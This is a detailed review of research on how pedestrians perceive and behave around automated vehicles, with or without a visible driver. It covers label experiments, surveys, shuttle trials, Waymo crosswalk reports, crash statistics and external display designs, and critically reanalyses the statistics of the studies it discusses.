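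Before the reveal, only 8 people's comments showed that they doubted the labels. Afterwards, 102 said they had not believed them. But 60 of those 102 had earlier reported that the self-driving cars behaved differently from the regular ones, so the team kept them and excluded the other 42, which left 1,091 people. The labels were assigned at random, so any consistent difference in driving that these people saw came from their expectations. A label can change how people interpret motion cues, as well as how they feel about them.

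The paper calls the cars "presumably" human-driven, which suggests that the drivers were hard to see. The survey described self-driving vehicles as carrying out all driving tasks but did not specify whether anyone was on board. Some participants may therefore have pictured an empty driver's seat and others an operator, even though the experiment kept what they could see of the seat constant.

### Converting ratings into seconds

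A drop of half a point on a rating scale means little to an engineer, so Gill and colleagues converted it into passing time, the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. When the pedestrian goes first, passing time is the safety margin. Ratings improved as passing time increased. On scales from −10 to 10, each extra second raised the yielding rating by 1.40 points, while the "self-driving" label lowered it by 0.35. The label therefore lowered the rating as much as shortening the passing time by 0.35 / 1.40 = 0.25 seconds.

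| Rating | Effect of the label, in points | Effect of one extra second, in points | Label's effect in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | −0.35 | +1.40 | −0.25 |
| Safety | −0.20 | +1.75 | −0.11 |
| Comfort | −0.45 | +1.12 | −0.40 |

On average, an automated car would have to leave 0.40 seconds more than a human-driven one for people to judge the pedestrian equally comfortable. This is a small effect compared with the same team's earlier finding that cars had to leave 1.2 seconds more than bicycles for equal comfort.

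The average is fairly precise in points because it pools more than a thousand people. The conversion from points to seconds is less certain. Passing time never varied within a clip, so the conversion rate comes from comparing eight clips that also differed in other ways. The statistical model includes a separate effect for each clip to account for those differences, but the data alone cannot separate the effect of passing time from the effects of a clip's other features. If a one-second change in passing time affected comfort ratings as much as it affected safety ratings, the same 0.45 points would equal 0.26 seconds instead of 0.40.

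### Do 85% of people need 3.7 more seconds?

Gill and colleagues also estimated the label's effect on each participant separately and called it that person's autonomy bias. Measured by comfort, 41% of people were sceptics, with a bias of at least one second against automated cars, 34% were optimists, with a bias of at least one second in their favour, and 25% were neutral. They conclude that automated cars would have to leave at least 3.7 seconds more than human-driven ones for 85% of people to find them equally comfortable. That figure is much larger than the label's average effect, and it is the one most likely to influence how companies program their cars.

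These individual estimates are very uncertain because each compares four ratings with four others. If a participant rates one of her "self-driving" clips 4.5 points lower, perhaps because the pedestrian reminds her of her grandmother, her average for those four clips falls by about 1.1 points. That drop is equivalent to a full second of passing time and is enough to make an unbiased participant look like a sceptic.

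The published figures show how much of the spread such accidents could produce. The comfort estimates had a standard deviation of 3.84 points across people, but the typical standard error of one person's estimate was 3.16 points, or 2.8 seconds. Only 13.5% of the estimates differed significantly from zero, where chance alone would yield about 5%. Subtracting the noise from the spread gives a rough idea of how much people really differ:

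```
Observed variance:    3.84²            ≈ 14.7
Variance from noise:  3.16² + 0.83²    ≈ 10.7   (0.83 = spread of the standard errors)
Real variance:        14.7 − 10.7      ≈  4.1
Real spread:          √4.1 ≈ 2.0 points, and 2.0 / 1.12 ≈ 1.8 seconds
```

If real biases follow a bell curve, 85% of people lie above a point 1.04 standard deviations below the average, so the extra time needed is 0.40 + 1.04 × 1.8, or about 2.3 seconds. The same assumption allows a harsher test, in which everybody has the same bias of −0.40 seconds and all the variation is noise.

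| | Extra time for 85% of people | Sceptics | Neutral | Optimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.7 s | 41% | 25% | 34% |
| After subtracting the noise | 2.3 s | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| What the method would report if everyone had the same bias | 3.4 s | 42% | 27% | 32% |

The last row is almost the same as the first, even though 0.40 seconds would satisfy everyone in the last row's imaginary population. The split into sceptics and optimists is therefore not evidence that the public is divided. More estimates were significant than chance would produce, so people probably do differ, but by less than the paper suggests.

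Even 2.3 seconds may be too high. Participants saw all the clips with one label before those with the other, so anyone who became stricter or more relaxed during the study would appear biased, and the standard errors would not reflect this. The clips also had passing times below four seconds, so a recommendation to add 3.7 seconds assumes that each second beyond the filmed range has the same effect as those within it.

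Gill and colleagues acknowledge that they had little statistical power to detect one person's bias. They defend the one-second threshold as large enough to matter in practice. That defence is reasonable when the bias is known accurately, but not when the typical error is almost three times the threshold.

Noise also affects the team's conclusion that the bias is an implicit attitude, strongly related to the attitudes people report but distinct from them. People's enthusiasm or anxiety about automated vehicles correlated at only 0.1 with their bias, and men were more enthusiastic than others but rated the labelled cars more harshly. But if only about 28% of the variance in the comfort estimates is real, noise would roughly halve any correlation with them. The true correlation may be nearer 0.2, which is still weak.

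### Perceived risk on a Greenwich street

Before trials of automated pods began in Greenwich, London, Hulse surveyed people who lived or worked there on a broader question. They rated the risk of becoming a road casualty as a pedestrian and as a car passenger, in both human-driven and automated traffic, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

The average risk rating for pedestrians was about the same for both kinds of traffic. Because the survey had 267 respondents, this is better evidence that the average effect is small than most null results in this field. If the individual differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the survey could estimate the average difference to within about 0.2 points. As in British Columbia, though, the average difference could be near zero because some people expect automated cars to be safer and others expect the opposite.

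Respondents thought that riding in an automated car among other automated cars was riskier than riding in a conventional car, and about as risky as walking near automated cars. Automation worried them more when they imagined being passengers than when they imagined being pedestrians, so a survey about riding in robotaxis is a poor guide to how people feel about crossing in front of them.

Hulse notes that an earlier British survey with the same questions, published in 2018, found that people thought pedestrians would be safer around automated vehicles. The two samples differed, so opinion may not have changed between the surveys, and neither result can be assumed to represent British pedestrians in general. Neither survey's description of traffic specified whether anyone would be in the driver's seat.

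### Intentions to cross

Surveys that ask people whether they would cross have produced opposite results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles*, found that people were more willing to cross in front of fully automated vehicles than human-driven ones in some risky situations. But in the Leeds experiment, participants who believed the vehicles were automated probably crossed less often.

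*Navigating the social-technological intersection* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the Australian and British results and adds one from China. The team showed 589 people videos of an approaching car and told them its speed, its distance and whether it was autonomous or manually driven. The type of vehicle affected people's choices, and those with more trust in autonomous vehicles were more willing to cross. But each of the nine combinations of speed and distance appeared in only one scene, so none appeared with both labels. Separating the effect of the label from the effects of speed and distance therefore depends more on the statistical model than it did in Vancouver, where the same clip carried either label.

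The Chinese respondents were also very cautious, refusing to cross in 74% of their choices, although the speeds and distances implied time gaps from 1.8 seconds to a comfortable 9. In a virtual reality experiment in Leeds with gaps of 3.5 and 5.5 seconds, people crossed about 70% of the time in front of cars that did not yield. The countries and tasks differ, but choosing to wait in a questionnaire also doesn't delay anyone.

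Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, looked for the reasons behind such intentions. They showed 212 people, mostly in the United States and with an average age of 29, a two-minute video about Level 5 vehicles, which would drive themselves everywhere, then asked them to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. The four statements about intending to cross had average ratings between 2.95 and 3.63, close to neutral. People were less inclined to agree that crossing would be safer than in front of a human-driven vehicle (2.85), and most rejected the idea of being distracted while crossing (1.89). These answers are some evidence against widespread overtrust, although respondents may have been unwilling to admit to it.

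A favourable attitude to the technology predicted the intention to cross far better than anything else. Other things being equal, people whose attitude was one standard deviation more favourable had an intention to cross about 0.65 standard deviations higher. The corresponding figure for perceived behavioural control, or how capable people felt of crossing, was 0.24. People with more trust tended to have a more favourable attitude, but in the model trust had no significant effect on perceived behavioural control.

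This last result is less informative than it seems, because the scales overlap heavily. Motamedi and colleagues used a standard test of whether scales measure different things. To pass, the perceived-control scale had to correlate with every other scale at less than 0.71. They report that their scales passed, but in their own table perceived control correlates with perceived safety at 0.77. It also correlates with trust at 0.70, so the model estimates separate effects from answers that mostly rise and fall together. The survey may largely show that people who like automated vehicles give favourable answers to every question about them.

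### From a questionnaire to the kerb

The Vancouver experiment can establish cause because the label was assigned to clips at random. But participants were judging someone else's crossing, so they did not have to decide when to go, and by the end of each clip they knew the pedestrian was unharmed. Their lower ratings may partly reflect their views on how machines should behave around people. The 0.40 seconds also expresses a difference in ratings as an amount of time and is not a measured delay in crossing. A pedestrian who feels less comfortable may cross just as promptly, as people in Leeds did in front of the empty car.

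Stated intentions concern the respondent's own crossing, but most respondents are predicting how they would treat a kind of vehicle they have never encountered. Respondents in the study by Motamedi and colleagues rated their experience with such vehicles at 1.7 out of 5. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, cite the further objection that written scenarios separate perception from action. A pedestrian on a street decides while watching the gap close, whereas a respondent who reads "the car is 35 metres away" has to imagine it closing. The survey in *Wait or cross?* showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated lorries in convoy, so they could at least see the gaps, but it included no human-driven lorries for comparison.

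People's stated crossing strategies may be more useful than their overall willingness to cross. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of 153 people, 41% said they would wait for a fully automated vehicle without an external display to stop before crossing in front of it, and another 22% would wait for it to slow. Most respondents thus expected to rely on the vehicle's motion, as pedestrians do in experiments.

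Results differ between places even when studies measure behaviour. Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026), in *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, sorted virtual-reality sessions by how much risk pedestrians took. Sessions with only automated vehicles differed significantly from those with only human-driven vehicles in Newcastle, England, but not in Toronto. The effect of a label in British Columbia may therefore not hold elsewhere.

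### Do people want someone in the driver's seat?

In *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles*, an earlier report on the same survey, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2023) found that people in British Columbia, when asked directly, were almost evenly split on whether to allow self-driving vehicles on public roads. But a large majority wanted such vehicles to have a human "driver" present, to be clearly identified, and to stay out of areas with many pedestrians, such as those near schools.

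People may support a rule requiring an operator on board because they want someone to handle emergencies or take the blame, yet not look for one when deciding whether to cross. In a video experiment reported in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), only 41% of participants called a driver's presence important to their own crossing decisions, and removing the driver or labelling the empty car barely changed when they chose to cross.

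The British Columbia report nevertheless recommends requiring a person in the driver's seat during the first phase, partly to give other road users "a familiar human presence with an oversight function". It also recommends that the vehicles be labelled as self-driving. Together, these measures would put a visible person in a car that pedestrians know is automated, as in the middle row of the table of felt safety. The label might make people slightly less comfortable, and the operator might reassure them. The experiment measured only the label, so it cannot show whether an operator would offset any of the 0.40 seconds.

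## Studies of real automated vehicles, staffed and empty

Many trials of real automated vehicles have put a human on board a vehicle that people know to be automated, a combination the British Columbia survey did not test. Hulse observed people around pods in Greenwich, and *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) analysed video from shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles* (Parkin, Crawford and colleagues, 2023) measured trust on a university campus in Bristol, and *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measured it on a public road in China.

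| Study | Who was on board | What pedestrians could see | What pedestrians knew about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulse | A steward and up to three passengers | Reflective windows hid the occupants' faces | Each pod had "driverless" on its body |
| Madigan and colleagues | An operator, at least some of the time | Not reported | Signs marked the shuttle's route |
| Parkin and colleagues | Safety operator in the front left seat, a participant in the front right | Presumably two people in the front | They had come to rate an automated vehicle |
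| Chang and colleagues | Safety operator in the front of the main test car | Not reported, though the car passed them again and again | Researchers called the car "fully unmanned" |

The entry for France and Greece is an inference. The paper says the shuttles had no driver on board, but it also mentions people walking up to a shuttle to talk to someone inside, most likely the operator.

None of the four teams compared the same vehicle with and without a visible person. Their results show how people treat slow or cautious automated vehicles with someone inside, but evidence of that person's effect has to come from other studies.

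### Crossing in front and stepping aside

In 66 of Hulse's 330 encounters, people reached an unmarked crossing point while a pod was approaching at about 9 mph. Only 11% waited for it to pass, while 48% crossed in front of it and 41% stepped out and walked round behind it. So 89% did not wait, compared with 60–65% in the studies of ordinary traffic that Hulse cites. This difference may not mean that people are bolder around pods, because ordinary traffic is usually faster than 9 mph and Hulse had no human-driven vehicle at the same spot for comparison.

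She counted a gap as unsafe if the pod was 10 metres away or less when the person stepped out. The pod would cover that distance in 2.4 seconds, and an average adult needs about 2.6 seconds to cross its lane. By this measure, 74% of those who did not wait accepted an unsafe gap. That figure exaggerates the risk because it includes people who walked behind the pod, and a nearby pod would soon be out of their way. Only about 17 of the 66 people walked in front of a pod that was within 10 metres.

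Hulse describes pedestrians as becoming less bold as they crossed. Of those who crossed in front of the pod, 19% (about six people) sped up, and of those who crossed behind it, 30% (about eight) slowed down. These numbers are small, and anyone who means to pass behind a moving vehicle may have to slow down for it. Only 15% hesitated, whereas in one earlier study of ordinary traffic, 41% of pedestrians stepped off the kerb and then stopped. Nobody at the crossing point tried to communicate with a pod.

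The other 264 encounters took place along a shared path, where people and pods met head-on or one overtook the other. When a pod came towards them, 95% of people moved aside, and when it came from behind, 73% did. The second figure may be lower only because some people did not hear the electric vehicle. Before the trial, when the path had no motor vehicles, 54% of people had walked in the middle or spread out across it. People in groups gave way less often than people on their own.

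Hulse interprets the stepping aside as discomfort, and contrasts it with the station car park in Leeds, where pedestrians got priority over human-driven vehicles in 65% of interactions. A simpler possible explanation is that the people in Greenwich were used to a path without vehicles and made room for the pods as they would for a delivery van. A van with a visible driver on the same path would have tested this.

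People in La Rochelle and Trikala also kept their distance from the shuttles where the street was wide enough. Madigan and colleagues classified 516 interactions, in which people crossed ahead of the shuttle 186 times and stopped to let it pass 37 times. At zebra crossings in Trikala, people stopped for the shuttle more often than expected under the researchers' statistical test, although pedestrians had priority there. They may have learned to stop because the shuttle did not have to obey the traffic lights at some junctions and did not seem to stop completely at one of the crossings.

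### Testing the vehicle

Five of the 516 interactions involved people testing the shuttle. In Trikala, a teenage girl stuck out her leg as it approached, and two middle-aged men, on separate occasions, jumped in front of it to see whether it would stop. In La Rochelle, two teenage boys ran back and forth ahead of it, and a middle-aged man did something similar while apparently communicating with the operator.

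Tests therefore made up about 1% of the interactions, or one for every five hours of video. Each shuttle had been running in its town for months, but many passers-by had probably encountered it only once or twice. An operator on board did not deter these six people, and one of them may have been performing for the operator. It is unknown how many more people would have tested an empty shuttle.

Hulse saw one clear case of the same kind. A young man noticed a pod behind him and deliberately stayed in front of it, making it follow him slowly. Eventually he swore or shouted at it, made an aggressive gesture and let it through. Another man made a pod stop by putting his face almost against its window, and gestured happily at whoever was inside. These two incidents came from 264 encounters on the path. *Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles*, which drew on 83 encounters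 from 220 hours of video in Oslo, also describes road users who took advantage of the shuttles' defensive driving, and warns that frequent hard stops could hurt passengers.

Near misses were more common than tests. Madigan and colleagues identified 14, of which 11 involved pedestrians. They put the rate at roughly one every three hours, but their recordings add up to just over 23 hours, which gives one every 1.7 hours. To check their judgement, they calculated the time to collision, which is the distance to the shuttle divided by its speed. One man jumped out 2.23 metres ahead of a shuttle moving at 2.86 metres per second, giving a time to collision of 0.78 seconds.

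Most of the other near misses do not look like dares. Five of the nine in Trikala happened at pedestrian crossings, where people probably expected the shuttle to give way. In both towns, some people had their backs to the shuttle and moved once they noticed it, so until then they could not have been reacting to who was in it.

### Trust after watching and after crossing

Parkin and colleagues recruited 134 people and analysed the ratings of the 95 who completed at least two circuits on the road. The pedestrians and cyclists among them stood on the footway while staff, one pushing a buggy with a dummy child, crossed in front of an automated Land Rover. The university had closed the roads to the public. After each manoeuvre, participants rated their trust in the vehicle from 0 to 10.

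Average ratings for the seven manoeuvres ranged from 7.7 to 8.4, and the 27 pedestrians gave scores similar to those of the other participants. The researchers conclude that the vehicle would need little explaining to the public. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because safety and insurance rules prevented participants from stepping into the road themselves.

The seating also makes the ratings harder to interpret. The Land Rover was left-hand drive, so the safety operator sat on the left and a participant sat on the right, where British drivers sit. To pedestrians, the participant was unintentionally a fictive driver, so a pedestrian's high score could partly reflect trust in a volunteer who had no controls.

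Trust rose from 7.7 to 8.2 when the Land Rover waited for an oncoming cyclist before passing a parked car. Parkin and colleagues suggest that seeing the vehicle give way reassured people. At the zebra crossing, however, trust fell from 8.4 to 8.1 when someone was crossing. Most of that fall came from participants inside the vehicle, whose average dropped from 8.6 to 7.9, so it is weak evidence of how pedestrians' trust changed.

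Chang and colleagues had 33 people each spend 20 minutes walking back and forth over a 15-metre zebra crossing without traffic lights, inside the area where commercial robotaxis operate. Buses, lorries, ordinary cars and robotaxis went by, and a car from the company Pony AI drove through repeatedly. A roof light showed when a vehicle was driving itself. The researchers paid participants and asked them to cross as many times as they safely could.

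Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after. The abstract reports that trust rose significantly, but the statistical model does not establish this. Its before-and-after comparison gives a p-value of 0.2, which is not evidence against a rise either. The model lets the change in trust depend on how comfortable each person felt about interacting with automated vehicles, so unless the researchers centred the comfort score, the test applies to a hypothetical person who scored zero on a scale that starts at 1. The model does show that trust was more strongly related to comfort afterwards (0.82 points of trust for each point of comfort) than before (0.69). However, participants rated their comfort at the end, together with the second trust questionnaire, which could by itself make those two ratings agree more closely.

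The model links careless crossing habits with higher trust both before and after the 20 minutes, but its final version kept no link between those habits and the change in trust. It therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that people with these habits gained more trust because the cars responded safely to their mistakes. The result is still worrying, because the people most likely to cross without looking were also the most trusting to begin with.

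In an earlier study, *Perceived Pedestrian Safety* (2019), de Miguel, Fuchshuber and colleagues also found that people became more confident the longer they interacted with driverless vehicles. The researchers filmed and questioned people at a marked crosswalk, and reactions ranged from trust to a degree of fear. It is unclear from the abstract whether anyone was on board the vehicles.

### What made them trust the car?

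Even if trust did rise among the 33 people in China, it is unclear how they understood the role of the man in the front of the Pony AI car, which they had been told was "fully unmanned". Some may have taken the phrase to mean only that software was driving, and regarded him as a back-up. Others may have decided that he was the driver and the researchers had exaggerated, or may not have looked. He never intervened, but participants could not tell that from the kerb.

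Participants' trust could have grown because the car kept stopping, because a man was there to stop it, or because 20 uneventful minutes at any crossing make people more relaxed. Trials with an empty front seat would have helped to separate the first two explanations, and a group that met only ordinary cars would have tested the third. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that every automated vehicle in the experiment prioritised safety, so they could not see how a failure or a near miss affects trust.

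Uneventful encounters are also weak evidence of a vehicle's reliability. The table gives the chance that a pedestrian who crosses in front of the same model 30 times will see it stop every time, for vehicles of different reliability.

| Vehicle stops in | Chance of 30 stops in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% of encounters | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A pedestrian who has seen an automated vehicle stop for her 30 times out of 30 can be fairly sure that it stops more than 90% of the time. She can hardly tell whether it stops 98% or 99.9% of the time, although at 98% it would fail to stop twenty times as often. If her trust keeps rising with every safe crossing, she can easily come to trust the vehicle more than her experience justifies.

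An operator adds to the problem by hiding some of the software's failures from pedestrians. If the software stops in 90% of encounters and an attentive operator catches 80% of its failures, pedestrians see a vehicle that stops in 98% of encounters. If the company then removed the operator, pedestrians' trust would stay the same, but failures would become five times as common. No sensible company would remove the operator from such an unreliable car, but the same arithmetic applies to more reliable ones.

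### A crosswalk in San Francisco

Most of the evidence on vehicles with nobody at the wheel comes from journalists, passengers and crash reports. The best-known account is by Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist in San Francisco who had trouble with Waymo's cars at a marked crosswalk near his home. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen of them failing to stop for him in one week.

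According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he took one step off the kerb and waited to see what the car did, repeating this more than 20 times. About three in ten cars stopped. He tried it in heavy and light traffic, with a second person, and with one foot stuck out, but could not work out what made the difference. With so few attempts, the true stopping rate at that crosswalk could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

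Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion, and factor in the speed and distance of other vehicles. It said a car might not stop if the cars next to it were not yielding. The company did not admit to breaking the law, but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement in how it interacts with pedestrians". Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for people in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts.

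Human drivers may have yielded no more often. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that the road has a 35 mph limit and that many human drivers in the video also drove straight through. Fowler did not publish a count for human drivers, so his figures cannot show that empty cars yield less often than human-driven ones.

They do count against the idea that a driverless car always gives way. In the invented game of chicken described earlier, stepping out was worthwhile only if the car would yield more than 99% of the time, and three in ten is far below that. But Fowler also found that he could make the cars stop by darting into the road, which he was unwilling to do regularly. If other pedestrians find the same, the cars' behaviour encourages people to rush out rather than pause to check.

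This could make hesitation self-reinforcing. If an empty driver's seat makes a pedestrian pause at the kerb for an extra second, software that looks for forward motion may classify her as not crossing, and the car may drive on. She would then have good reason to pause again next time. Fowler's trust fell with exposure, and he wrote that his family had learned that the safest place around an automated vehicle is inside it. His falling trust is compatible with the rising trust in China, because in both cases people had learned from what the cars did.

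The cars' behaviour also changes from year to year. In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described them as more assertive and "getting impatient with pedestrians". Yet the stories residents sent in for Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) included complaints about cars that freeze at minor obstacles and hold up traffic. Pedestrians in San Francisco may have met both kinds of behaviour, and a change in how they act could be a response to either.

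### Standing in the way

Some people exploit the cars' caution, though the reported cases have little to do with crossing the road. 404 Media's *Men Harassed a Woman in a Driverless Waymo* describes two men in San Francisco who blocked a car by standing in front of it and asked the woman inside for her number. Shouting at them to get out of the way had no effect. Newser's *It's a Risk of Driverless Taxis That May Come as a Surprise* (2024) summarises interviews with four passengers, three of them women, who had frightening encounters in Waymo cars, often late at night. In one, a man who seemed to be holding a knife tried to get in.

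These cars carried passengers but had no one in the driver's seat. On the social account, people outside should hold back when someone is on board, because they don't want to annoy anyone. Here the men blocked the cars because of the person on board. They had no need to fear a driver, who might have reversed, edged forward or got out. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't move the car and would be unwise to get out.

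Having a human at the wheel might therefore protect passengers even if it doesn't change how pedestrians cross. The two news reports are not enough to estimate how much, because taxi drivers and their passengers get harassed too, journalists hear mainly about the worst incidents, and neither report gives the number of trips needed to calculate a rate.

Crowds can hold up a robotaxi without meaning to. One commenter on Slashdot recalled a Waymo that had just picked up passengers, then sat at a stop sign for at least five minutes while a stream of people crossed to a car park. The commenter thought a human driver would have got through. Others replied that a driver who obeyed the law would have waited just as long, and that the junction needed traffic lights. Both views could be right. The pedestrians may have behaved as usual, and a human driver may have got through only by pushing in.

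### Why crash rates cannot settle it

Driverless cars have now covered tens of millions of miles, but their crash figures are at most indirect evidence of how pedestrians react to them. In a July 2026 report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. They read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower.

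Waymo's rate of crashes involving pedestrians was 76% lower than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on a single Waymo crash in about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 18,723 such crashes in 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 4.2. If Waymo's true rate were the same as human drivers', the chance of one crash or none in 50 million miles would be about 8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher.

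More miles will narrow that range, but they won't reveal what pedestrians did, because a crash rate has at least two parts:

crashes per mile = risky encounters per mile × share of risky encounters that end in a crash

Very different kinds of behaviour can produce the ratio that Teoh and colleagues found. Pedestrians help to determine the first part, and the vehicle's braking strongly influences the second.

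| Risky encounters per mile, compared with human drivers | Share ending in a crash, compared with human drivers | Crash rate, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| The same number | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Half as many | 0.48 | 0.24 |

In the first row, the empty seat has made pedestrians reckless, but the cars have braked well enough to avoid hitting them. In the last row, pedestrians have become wary, so the cars deserve less of the credit for pedestrians' safety. The comparison with human drivers also depends on where the cars drive. In the Bay Area, Waymo operated mainly within San Francisco, while the figures for human drivers also cover Oakland and other surrounding places, where drivers may meet fewer pedestrians per mile.

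The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the empty seat, because the software changes at the same time. Comparing Waymo's driverless cars with its own supervised ones would come closer, and the federal records include crashes with a human on board. But Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so nobody can calculate the crash rate for the supervised cars.

A "driverless" car may be empty or carry passengers. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, 31 had nobody in them and 33 had passengers. Crash records also omit the most likely effects of an empty driver's seat, such as a pedestrian staring at the car, waiting an extra second or letting it go first.

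## Design: what can stand in for the driver

Without a driver to nod at them, pedestrians may take an extra look or hesitate for a second. Designers can program the car to slow down in a way that pedestrians can read from the kerb, so that they need no signal from a driver. They can also fit an external display, often called an eHMI, to replace the nod or wave. A lamp or label that marks the car as automated shows pedestrians that the person they see in the front isn't driving, but it doesn't replace the driver's signals.

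### Braking that people can see

Pedestrians in virtual reality relied mainly on the car's motion, so designers should start by making that motion clearer. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which people felt comfortable and started crossing quickly when cars slowed early and lightly, while harsh braking made them avoid the car. They also mention less familiar ideas, such as making the car's nose dip visibly as it brakes or having the car move sideways to show what it will do.

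*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator experiment in Leeds that varied when an automated car began to brake. Sixty people walked across a one-lane street projected around them in a large room, and the car came round a bend at 30 mph. When it yielded, it began to brake either 43 or 33 metres away, and it always stopped 3 metres short. Braking from 43 metres was gentler, and the car stopped about 0.7 seconds later.

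The earlier braking raised trust only slightly. Kaleefathullah (2020) reports the ratings in *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!*, a master's thesis on the same experiment. When the car showed no light signal, average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 0.1 points higher with the earlier braking in one group and 0.3 points higher in the other. By 7.5 seconds into the trial, people had also walked only about 17 to 37 centimetres further. These differences are based on just three trials per person for each kind of braking.

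Early braking may help less than expected because it is usually gentle, and gentle braking is hard to see. In the earlier Leeds experiment with attentive, distracted and absent drivers, most people waited until a gently braking car had almost stopped. A car designed to work without a driver's signals needs to slow down noticeably as well as early. Stopping further back might also help, but neither experiment varied the stopping distance, which was always 3 metres in the Leeds experiment and 4 metres in Lyu's videos.

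### A face on the bonnet in Nottingham

Large and colleagues used their hidden-driver car to test how passing pedestrians responded to three displays. They also drove the car without a display, but never with the driver visible. The study can therefore show what a display adds to a car that looks empty, but not whether the display makes pedestrians behave as they would in front of a visible driver.

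The most human-like display was a face on the bonnet. Its eyes moved from side to side, and when the car yielded, the face smiled next to a speech bubble with the words "I am giving way". The least human-like display showed a picture of a car and the words "giving way". The third, more abstract display was a single light that moved from side to side above the windscreen like an eye, then narrowed and blinked when the car yielded. The car gave way to everybody, and a researcher in the back changed the message as it began to brake so that the displays matched its motion.

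| | Face | Car picture and text | Moving light | No display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians filmed | 276 | 71 | 74 | 99 |
| Average crossing time | 8.5 s | 8.0 s | Not reported | 7.6 s |
| Average looking time | 2.9 s | 2.3 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Made a hand gesture | 9% | 18% | 22% | 9% |
| Survey respondents who trusted the message | 12 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 5 of 18 | Does not apply |

Only 4 of the 520 pedestrians walked behind the car, and over 80% in each condition kept their pace. But people looked at the face on the bonnet for a second longer than at the car without a display, and took 0.9 seconds longer to cross. Large and colleagues attribute this to curiosity rather than confusion, and some people did stop to take photographs. Even if they are only curious, pedestrians who look at the bonnet while crossing are not watching the other traffic.

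Crowds may also explain part of the slower crossing. The team filmed each condition for about 32 minutes, yet almost four times as many people crossed in front of the face as in front of the car picture. The face must have been shown at busier times, perhaps between lectures, when people get in each other's way.

The researchers write that the face received the highest ratings for clarity, confidence and trust. In their counts, it led only for clarity, by one person. More respondents trusted the car picture with text, but with 23 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The moving light did clearly worse, as 15 of 18 respondents found it unclear. The survey measured trust in the message, so it provides no comparison with the car that had no display.

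Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 37 said they had trusted the car to stop. Only 17 had noticed the display before deciding, and 10 said it had influenced them. Most respondents said the most important information at the time was the car's speed or its distance. But when the researchers asked what a future automated vehicle should communicate, 25 of 35 answers mentioned explicit signals such as gestures, lights, sounds or eye contact. People seem to expect something to replace the driver's signals, even after they have crossed without a replacement.

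The gestures are weaker evidence of such a wish. Of the 63 people who gestured, 47 were apparently thanking the car. Some may have believed that it had a driver. *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary report on the study, suggests that others may have waved instinctively because they are used to human drivers.

### Faster decisions and more trust

Displays have done better in laboratories. In the video experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 60 participants pressed a key when they judged it safe to cross. A yielding car stopped 8 seconds after it appeared. Without a display, participants pressed the key at 8.6 seconds on average, whether the driver's seat was occupied or empty. When a pedestrian symbol lit up on the grille as braking began, they pressed it at 7.5 seconds on average, before the car had stopped. They also rated this car's message the clearest, at 8.7 out of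 9.

The display for cars that were not yielding worked less well. It was a flashing symbol of an automated vehicle, meant to show that the car would keep going. Participants rated it clearer than no display, but slightly more of them chose to cross in front of the car when the symbol flashed. Some may have taken any flashing symbol as a signal to cross.

Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, tested a display that projects a vehicle's path for the next three seconds onto the ground. Eighteen people walked through a virtual area that pedestrians and small automated vehicles share without separate lanes. When several vehicles were present, people reported more trust, a greater sense of safety and less mental effort with the projected paths than without them.

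A projected path shows pedestrians where a vehicle will go, while a driver's nod shows only that it will wait. Projection suits slow vehicles best, because a path covering three seconds of travel is about 8 metres long at 10 km/h, the experiment's top speed, but 40 metres long at 30 mph. Sunlight can also wash out the projection. When several vehicles changed their motion at once, nine participants had trouble reading the paths quickly enough, and their trust fell. Eight felt that pedestrians should have priority in such places and that the paths intruded on their space. Yue and colleagues measured ratings rather than how safely people walked, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified.

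### When the light came on and the car kept going

The Leeds car also had a display, a band of white light that pulsed when the car was yielding. For half the participants, it came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others one second after. People trusted the car more with the light than without it, and those who saw the light early also crossed earlier.

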